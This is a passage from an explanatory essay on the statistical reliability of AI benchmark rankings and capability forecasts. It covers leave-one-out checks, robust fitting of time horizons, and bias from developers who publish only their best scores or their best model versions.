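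Trying every combination of scores quickly becomes impractical. The 4,905 scores in the filtered table from August 2026 form about 12 million possible pairs. Economists and social scientists have the same problem with large surveys. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), by Tamara Broderick and colleagues, introduced a fast approximation that estimates the influence of every data point and looks for the small group whose removal would change a conclusion most. They found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results from well-known economics studies, even when the standard errors were small.

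This can happen even when standard errors are small, because a standard error measures how much a result would vary between random samples, not how much it depends on a few measurements. Standard errors also shrink as a sample grows. Suppose 10,000 measurements follow a bell curve with an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. The average is three standard errors above zero, which researchers would normally treat as strong evidence, yet removing the highest 1.1% of the measurements would bring it down to zero. With a million such measurements, the average would be 30 standard errors above zero, and removing the highest 1.1% would still be enough.

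In practice, samples are always missing some of their intended data. Broderick and colleagues point out that researchers can't find some people, others refuse to answer, and some answers get lost. A table of benchmark scores is missing far more than 1% of its possible entries, and they aren't missing at random.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to AI, with Broderick as one of the authors. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site's ranking uses almost the same equation as the ECI:

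chance that model A beats model B = sigmoid(A's rating − B's rating)

Each vote is like a score on a benchmark with a single question, except that the opponent takes the place of the question.

Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. That is one or two votes if this was the dataset of around 50,000 on which Huang and colleagues timed their method. The ranking wasn't necessarily badly wrong, because sensitivity depended on how far apart the models' ratings were, and a very small change in the data can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. But ranking first on such a list is weak evidence that a model is better than the one in second place.

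The method uses the approximation only to choose which votes to remove and then recalculates the ratings exactly, so every reversal it reports is real. It can still miss reversals, because the approximation may not identify the most damaging set of votes. A ranking that passes the check is therefore probably, but not certainly, stable.

Rankings from MT-bench, another set of comparisons between models' answers, were noticeably more stable. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench used expert judges and carefully written prompts. Rankings based on people's votes were not systematically more or less fragile than those based on AI judges' votes.

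### Leaving out each model

Leaving out a whole model tests whether the forecast depends on that model's scores or its measured time horizon. Donahue's April 2026 forecast for Claude Mythos Preview includes enough data for a worked example. It is a regression of the logarithm of the time horizon on a capability estimate from developers' own scores. The estimate's scale is like the ECI's, but its points are not the same size. A straight line fitted to 14 models, from o1-preview to Opus 4.6, predicted a time horizon of 16.4 hours for Mythos Preview.

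Refitting the line to the same data without each model in turn gives predictions between 14.9 and 17.5 hours:

| Model left out | Predicted horizon for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| None | 16.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.9 hours |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 15.6 hours |
| o1-preview | 16.8 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.2 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17.5 hours |

No single model decides this forecast. Opus 4.6 shifts it most in one direction and Codex in the other, as expected for models near the top of the line.

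The same check can measure how well the line predicts a model that wasn't used to fit it. Donahue reports a median error of 9% for this fit, which is encouraging, but a median doesn't show how large the worst errors are. One of the worst was for Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the data. The line fitted to the other 13 models predicts 8.3 hours for it, about 31% below the 12 hours that METR measured. This error matters most because predicting the strongest model from weaker ones is much more like the real task than predicting a model in the middle.

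Leaving models out when fitting the line also doesn't test the new model's own capability estimate. Mythos Preview's estimate of 186.6 came from ten scores, several of them near the ceiling, such as 94.6% on GPQA Diamond and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If its true capability were 5 points lower, the same line would predict 12 hours, a bigger change than leaving out any one of the 14 models causes. A forecaster should therefore remove the new model's scores one at a time, as well as the models used to fit the line.

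For its own data, METR adapts the check by leaving out a whole family of similar tasks at a time. If it removed only one task, a nearly identical task in the same family would make the missing result too easy to predict. For the same reason, it may make sense to leave out related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, together.

### Fits that tolerate an unusual score

An ordinary least-squares fit minimizes the sum of squared errors, so large misses have a strong influence on it. One miss of 12 points adds as much to that sum as 36 misses of 2 points. Under a heavy-tailed noise model, scores are usually close to the curve but occasionally very far from it. A large miss is then less improbable, so the fit doesn't move as far to reduce it.

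Suppose we replace the bell curve in the four-score example with Student's t distribution, a standard heavy-tailed choice, using four degrees of freedom and a scale of 2 points. The estimate falls from 153 to about 150.5, and the unusual score's share of the weight falls from 25% to less than 4%. The median of the four values is also 150.5.

This protects an estimate from a typing mistake, a faulty test run or a strength that applies to only one benchmark. It works only when most of the other scores agree. If the implied capabilities are 150, 151, 162 and 163, the fit can't identify which pair is unusual. With two scores, it can't even detect an outlier. And when several scores share an error, such as inflated results from the same developer, the fit may discount the one accurate score that disagrees with them.

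An unusual result can pull METR's time horizon curve in an unexpected direction. METR fits an S-shaped curve, which predicts that a model will almost never fail very short tasks, but models sometimes do. The fitting program penalizes a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. To reduce that penalty, it makes the curve shallower, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one.

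METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR then tried several fits that are less sensitive to such failures. One used a curve with much thicker tails, another assumed that even on trivial tasks a model succeeds at most 99.5% of the time, and others minimised squared errors. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Estimates for other models changed less, because METR had more tasks that were too long for them.

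The greater tolerance didn't clearly improve predictions. In the test that left out families of tasks, the ordinary S-curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information. For a model with few results, using information from other models may help more than a complicated rule for handling outliers.

### Reporting a range

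A forecaster can also report the results of every reasonable fit instead of choosing one. Donahue tried six types of curve on a larger set of 19 models, and their predictions for Mythos Preview ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, with four of the six between 10 and 17 hours. Predictions from six individual benchmarks ranged from 5.4 to 18.1 hours. A reader who saw only the headline prediction of 16 hours and its R² of 0.977 would expect a much narrower range.

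In the February forecast, one refit put Opus far ahead of Codex, and the next put Codex slightly ahead. Reporting a range would have made it obvious that the data couldn't rank them.

Unlike a 90% interval, a range of refits has no known chance of containing the true value. The range depends on which alternatives the forecaster tried, and one absurd curve can make it much wider. The alternatives may also all share a mistake. The followers' averages and the forecaster's own guesses for Opus and Codex ranged from 7.9 to 8.7 hours, while the corrected measurements were 12.0 hours for Opus and 5.8 for Codex.

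### When the unusual score is right

In all these checks, disagreement is a reason for suspicion, but a real advance also looks like an outlier at first. For example, both the followers and the forecaster expected much less of Opus 4.6 than METR found, and a fit designed to ignore its unusual ARC-AGI-2 score would have made the prediction worse.

Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had also looked like an outlier. METR's first estimate for it was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit 4.4 times as high, and some observers warned against reading much into it. METR then increased its number of tasks by 34%, as it reports in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The new estimate was 11% higher, and its upper limit was only 2.3 times the estimate. After the March correction, the estimate was 4.9 hours, almost the same as the first.

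Experts can also be too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisits the software engineering forecasts she made on January 14 for the whole of 2026. Within about a month, they already looked much too conservative to her.

One exceptional score can outweigh three ordinary ones. Suppose a model's results on three older benchmarks imply a capability of about 150, and its result on a new one implies 162. If the older benchmarks have a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 95.3% on them and a model at 162 should score 98.5%. A difference of about 3 percentage points so close to the ceiling is weak evidence against 162.

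The weight formula accounts for this. If the new score is near 50% and the benchmarks have equal slopes and noise, each older score gets about 18% of the new score's weight, and the combined estimate is about 158 rather than 153. Removing the new score returns the estimate to 150 but discards about 65% of the information. A large influence can mean that a result is wrong or that it is the only one able to measure the model.

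The best way to find out is to run another hard benchmark on which the model is likely to score between 10% and 90%. It should test a different skill, since a second set of visual puzzles would probably reflect the same narrow strength. If the advance is general, the new result should also be well above 150. Such evidence was available for Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and, by Donahue's figures, 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, less than one percentage point above Opus 4.6.

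## Scores that developers choose to publish

Missing scores can distort an estimate, depending on why they are missing. The forecaster who compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3-Codex suspected that both developers had published only flattering scores.

### Why a score is missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds, according to what makes a gap more or less likely.

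| Rubin's term | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing connected with the scores | A server failed during the test run |
| Missing at random | Only things that are observed | Nobody ran a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark |
| Missing not at random | The missing score itself | A developer got a poor result and withheld it |

("Missing at random" is a confusing name, because such gaps can follow a very regular pattern.)

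On a public leaderboard of 4,576 open models, Kearns found that 181 had incomplete results, and that size, publication date and overall performance didn't explain which ones. The gaps seem unrelated to the scores, so dropping those models makes an analysis slightly less precise but shouldn't bias it.

A capability scale can also cope with the 2023 model. Its score on the new benchmark would probably have been low, but its older scores already show that it is weak, and other models show how hard the new benchmark is. More formally, the probability of the whole record has two parts:

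(probability of the published scores) × (probability of this pattern of gaps, given what is observed)

If which scores are missing depends only on observed data, the probability of that pattern is the same whatever the model's true capability, so a fit can leave that probability out and still estimate capability correctly. This assumes that the equation for the scores is correct and that enough models were tested on more than one benchmark to link the benchmarks together. The equation doesn't need to include release date, as long as newer models score higher only because they are more capable.

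When a developer withholds poor results, a missing score is evidence that the model did badly on that benchmark. An estimate that ignores this evidence will tend to overstate the model's capability.

Matrix completion is more sensitive than a capability scale to which scores are missing. The standard mathematical guarantees assume that every cell in the table is equally likely to be filled, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their table breaks this assumption. BenchPress can also underrate a strong model that has taken only hard tests, so its predictions may shift even with gaps that a capability scale can handle.

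The same testing policy can leave gaps in the data that are harmless or harmful to capability estimates, depending on what the developer publishes. Suppose a developer runs an expensive agent benchmark only on models that did well on a cheap one. If it publishes the cheap benchmark's scores, the published data account for the missing agent scores, and the gaps are harmless. If it withholds them, the gaps depend on hidden results and can bias the estimates. Nobody can tell from the published scores alone which case applies.

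*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulated all three kinds of gap in tables of models' answers. When the gaps depended on the missing answers, mirt, a standard program for item response theory, consistently failed to return an estimate. This failure is at least visible, unlike a biased estimate returned without warning.

### How far the best four scores mislead

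Suppose a model's true capability is 150 and its developer runs ten benchmarks. Each score implies a capability, and these estimates follow a bell curve around 150 with a standard deviation of 4 points. They vary partly because of luck and partly because the model is better at some things than others. The developer publishes the four scores that imply the highest capability.

On average, those four imply capabilities of 156.2, 154.0, 152.6 and 151.5. Their mean is 153.6, which is 3.6 points too high. This error equals about three months of progress at the best models' recent pace. It would raise a predicted time horizon by almost two thirds under the rule of 5 ECI points per doubling.

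The four scores also look consistent. Their standard deviation is 2, half the true scatter, and a 90% interval based on it runs from 151.2 to 155.9, which excludes the true value. Leaving out one score at a time gives estimates from 152.7 to 154.3, so that check doesn't reveal the error either.

The error depends on how many benchmarks the developer ran, which outsiders usually don't know.

| Benchmarks run | Average error from publishing the best four |
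|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 5.3 points |

A longer list of published scores doesn't necessarily give a better estimate. If the developer ran 100 benchmarks and published the best 40, the average would be 3.9 points too high. The usual standard error would be only 0.6 points, so the estimate would look much more precise while being slightly worse.

Selective publication causes larger errors in the filled-in scores than in the capability estimate. The six withheld results imply an average capability of 147.6, which is 6 points below the average implied by the published results. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the score predicted from the published results would be 59%, while the withheld scores would average about 44%.

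The accuracy tests described earlier couldn't have detected this. All the scores held out in them had been published, so the tests measured only how well the methods predict results that someone was willing to publish.

If every developer selected scores in the same way, much of the error would cancel. Every model would look 3.6 points better, the fit would estimate every benchmark to be 3.6 points easier, and the gaps between models would stay the same. The gaps become wrong when developers select differently. A model whose developer publishes every score will look 3.6 points worse than an equally good model whose developer publishes only its best four.

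None of this requires a false score. All four published results could be exactly reproducible, and the estimate would still be wrong.

### Comparing reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this in their data. They labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones. They then estimated the models' capabilities from each group separately, and repeated the comparison using different benchmarks to fix the scale.

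The models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 ECI points. That is more than a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, although the paper describes it as a sixth.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers randomly split the benchmarks into two groups, 100 times for each choice of reference benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. Random groups therefore differed by at least this much about one time in five, so the result was not statistically significant.

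This result is weak evidence that the effect is absent. The measured difference is nearly as large as the 3.6 points in the example. The average p-value implies that a difference would have to be roughly 5 or 6 ECI points to count as significant, so the test could easily miss a bias that matters when comparing two close competitors.

The test is also poorly suited to detecting withheld scores, because it labels whole benchmarks rather than individual results. If any developer has reported a score on a benchmark, the test counts every model's score on it as reported, no matter who ran the benchmark. Epoch AI itself ran three of the nine reported benchmarks (FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified). Hiding a SWE-bench result would therefore not have helped a developer, because Epoch AI's score would still be in the data.

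The test could better detect training towards a benchmark, where a developer improves its model specifically on the tasks in a popular benchmark. Such training raises the score no matter who runs the benchmark. But a significant difference wouldn't have proved this either, because the two groups of benchmarks measure different skills. The unreported benchmarks on the researchers' list include a geography test, a factory-building game and creative writing, and models could be worse at those for other reasons.

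### Choosing which version to show

Developers can also run several versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The site let some developers test unreleased versions privately and choose which one to make public. Among the private versions tested between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 from Meta, all before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

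To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclose this.)

The paper's simulations are harder to use, because it gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The experiment allows a rough calculation, since each identical copy's rating had a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies should be expected to rate about 21 points too high through luck alone. Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best one gains more, but part of that gain reflects a better model.

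The practice may extend to ordinary benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A list of scores compiled this way includes each version's best results and omits its weaker ones, so it doesn't describe any single model.

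Choosing the test settings has a similar effect. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with their scores under a range of plausible instructions. For most models, the published score was above the median of those scores. The paper notes that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the instruction that worked best during development. Epoch AI's rule of taking a model's highest score under any setting also favours models tested in more ways.

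Few studies directly measure what developers leave out. *GardenBench* (2026), for example, lists selective publication as a well-documented concern about benchmarks, but it cites earlier work rather than counting withheld scores. The Chatbot Arena evidence shows that developers published selectively when they had the opportunity, but it doesn't show how many poor results are missing from a typical model announcement.

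### Training towards a benchmark

Singh and colleagues also tested how much training on one kind of task can raise a score. They trained a model with different proportions of data from Chatbot Arena, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Using ArenaHard to measure general capability would therefore have greatly overstated the model's progress.

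The size of the effect varies between models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an audit that compared scores on public test questions with scores on new ones. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the public questions word for word, but the correlation was only 0.36, and many leading models showed little sign of the problem. Subtracting the same amount from every model's score would therefore lower some scores too much and others too little.

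### How many scores come from developers

Selective reporting is more likely to affect a score table if developers supplied most of the scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give inconsistent figures for the developers' share. In their description of data collection, they say that roughly half of the scores come from a source other than the model's developer, but in a chart caption they say that roughly four in five come from the developer's own materials.

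The difference might be a matter of definition. A model's score can appear in its own announcement, in a competitor's or on an independent leaderboard. If "four in five" covers all developers' documents, then about 50% of the scores would come from the model's own developer, 30% from competitors and 20% from independent sources. The paper doesn't confirm this, but the released data lists a source for every score, so a count would settle it. Either way, the model's own developer supplied at least about half of the scores.

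The figures also partly reflect the researchers' decision to prefer developers' documents to leaderboards when sources gave different scores. Some of the developers' scores therefore have an independent alternative. The August 2026 update keeps 2,756 such alternatives alongside the main scores, so readers can rebuild the table giving priority to independent results.

A model's scores in competitors' announcements may be biased in the opposite direction, because a developer has reason to show benchmarks on which its own model wins. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models and found that 22 had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, so the same score in several reports may come from a single test run. Only eight reports reran the competing models under one setup, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party.

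### Running the tests independently

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might cherry-pick the scores they report. It therefore runs its own tests, publishes the scores regardless of the outcome, and collects results from independent leaderboards that do the same. The ECI uses developers' reports mainly for older benchmarks, so it is less exposed to cherry-picking than a table built from developers' announcements.

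Adding independent scores reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the example, adding four independent scores to the developer's best four halves the bias, from 3.6 points to 1.8. Getting it below 1 point takes eleven independent scores. Ignoring the developer's scores can work better than averaging them in. A single score on a benchmark chosen in advance has a typical error of 4 points, almost the same as the 3.9 points for the average of the developer's best four. The average of two such scores has a typical error of 2.8 points.

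One drawback of independent testing is that it covers fewer benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compares 5,371 developer-reported scores with 5,441 scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests. The developers' scores cover 148 benchmarks but fill only 10.3% of the table of models and benchmarks, while Artificial Analysis fills 64.2% of its table but covers only 14 benchmarks. Independent evaluators also need access to the model, which can mean waiting until after its release. Independent testing also doesn't undo the effects of training a model towards a benchmark.

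Developers' scores do contain useful information. When Lin and Lin used all the reported benchmarks instead of a selected ten, the rank correlation between their capability estimates and results on held-out benchmarks rose from 0.80 to 0.84. But developers had reported the held-out results too, so the improvement doesn't show that the estimates are free of selection bias.

Lin and Lin also address the related problem of developers reporting many similar tests that all suit their model. They split weight among similar benchmarks, calculating the split separately for each model from the benchmarks its developer reports. This limits how much a developer can gain by reporting five coding tests instead of one, but it can't recover a mathematics score that the developer left out.

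### Correcting for selection

The right discount for a developer-reported score depends on how selective the developer was, so lowering every score by a fixed amount, though simpler, penalizes a developer that published everything. There is also little reason to lower a score that independent runs have reproduced. Most developers' GPQA scores agree closely with Epoch AI's, as one would expect if the main problem is missing scores rather than false ones.

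A more principled method is to include the chance of publication in the statistical model. For each published score, it accounts for how likely the AI model was to get that score and how likely the developer was to publish it. A missing score is also evidence, because the statistical model considers every score the AI model might have got and how likely the developer was to withhold each one.

Suppose developers publish 80% of the results that are better than a model's true capability would predict and 20% of those that are worse. With a scatter of 4 points, the published scores are 1.9 points too high on average, and the program can subtract this bias. If the true rates are 60% and 40%, the bias is only 0.6 points. These rates are hard to estimate because a withheld result looks the same as a test the developer never ran. Without outside information, the correction depends heavily on assumptions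 about the shape of the scatter.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing, rather than guessing how many it did test. If one version has a 5% chance of showing a given lead through luck, the best of 27 independent versions has a 75% chance. But versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so in the scenarios Yang and Chen examined, 27 versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

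When the method was applied to 394 leads of one model over the next on a public leaderboard, 391 were too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested no hidden versions. One of the other three would lose its support if the developer had tested three or more versions. Selection is thus often a secondary problem, because sampling noise alone makes most close rankings unreliable.

The same approach works for selected benchmarks. Suppose the model with four published scores averages 153.6 and a competitor with complete, independent results is at 151. If the scatter is 4 points, the first model is still barely ahead if its developer ran seven benchmarks and published the best four, but falls behind if the developer ran eight. A reader can then judge whether the developer probably ran more than seven, which is almost certain for a major release.

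### Keeping a public record

Shared repositories make it easier to see where a score came from. One of them, Every Eval Ever, had more than 200,000 results by May 2026, and each record can show whether the model's developer, an independent party or the submitter ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) uses such labels to flag scores that only the developer has reported. An analyst can then refit a scale without those scores and see how much each model's position changes.

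A repository contains only the results that people submit. Batzner and colleagues say their coverage depends on who takes part and what data is available, and five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. Copied scores can also be mistaken for independent confirmation if the records don't identify the original run.

Stricter rules against deleting results would help with those that reach a shared platform. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once. Every Eval Ever already keeps accepted records unchanged and handles mistakes through visible corrections or retractions. Neither rule applies to benchmarks that developers run on their own computers, where they can see the scores before deciding whether to publish them.
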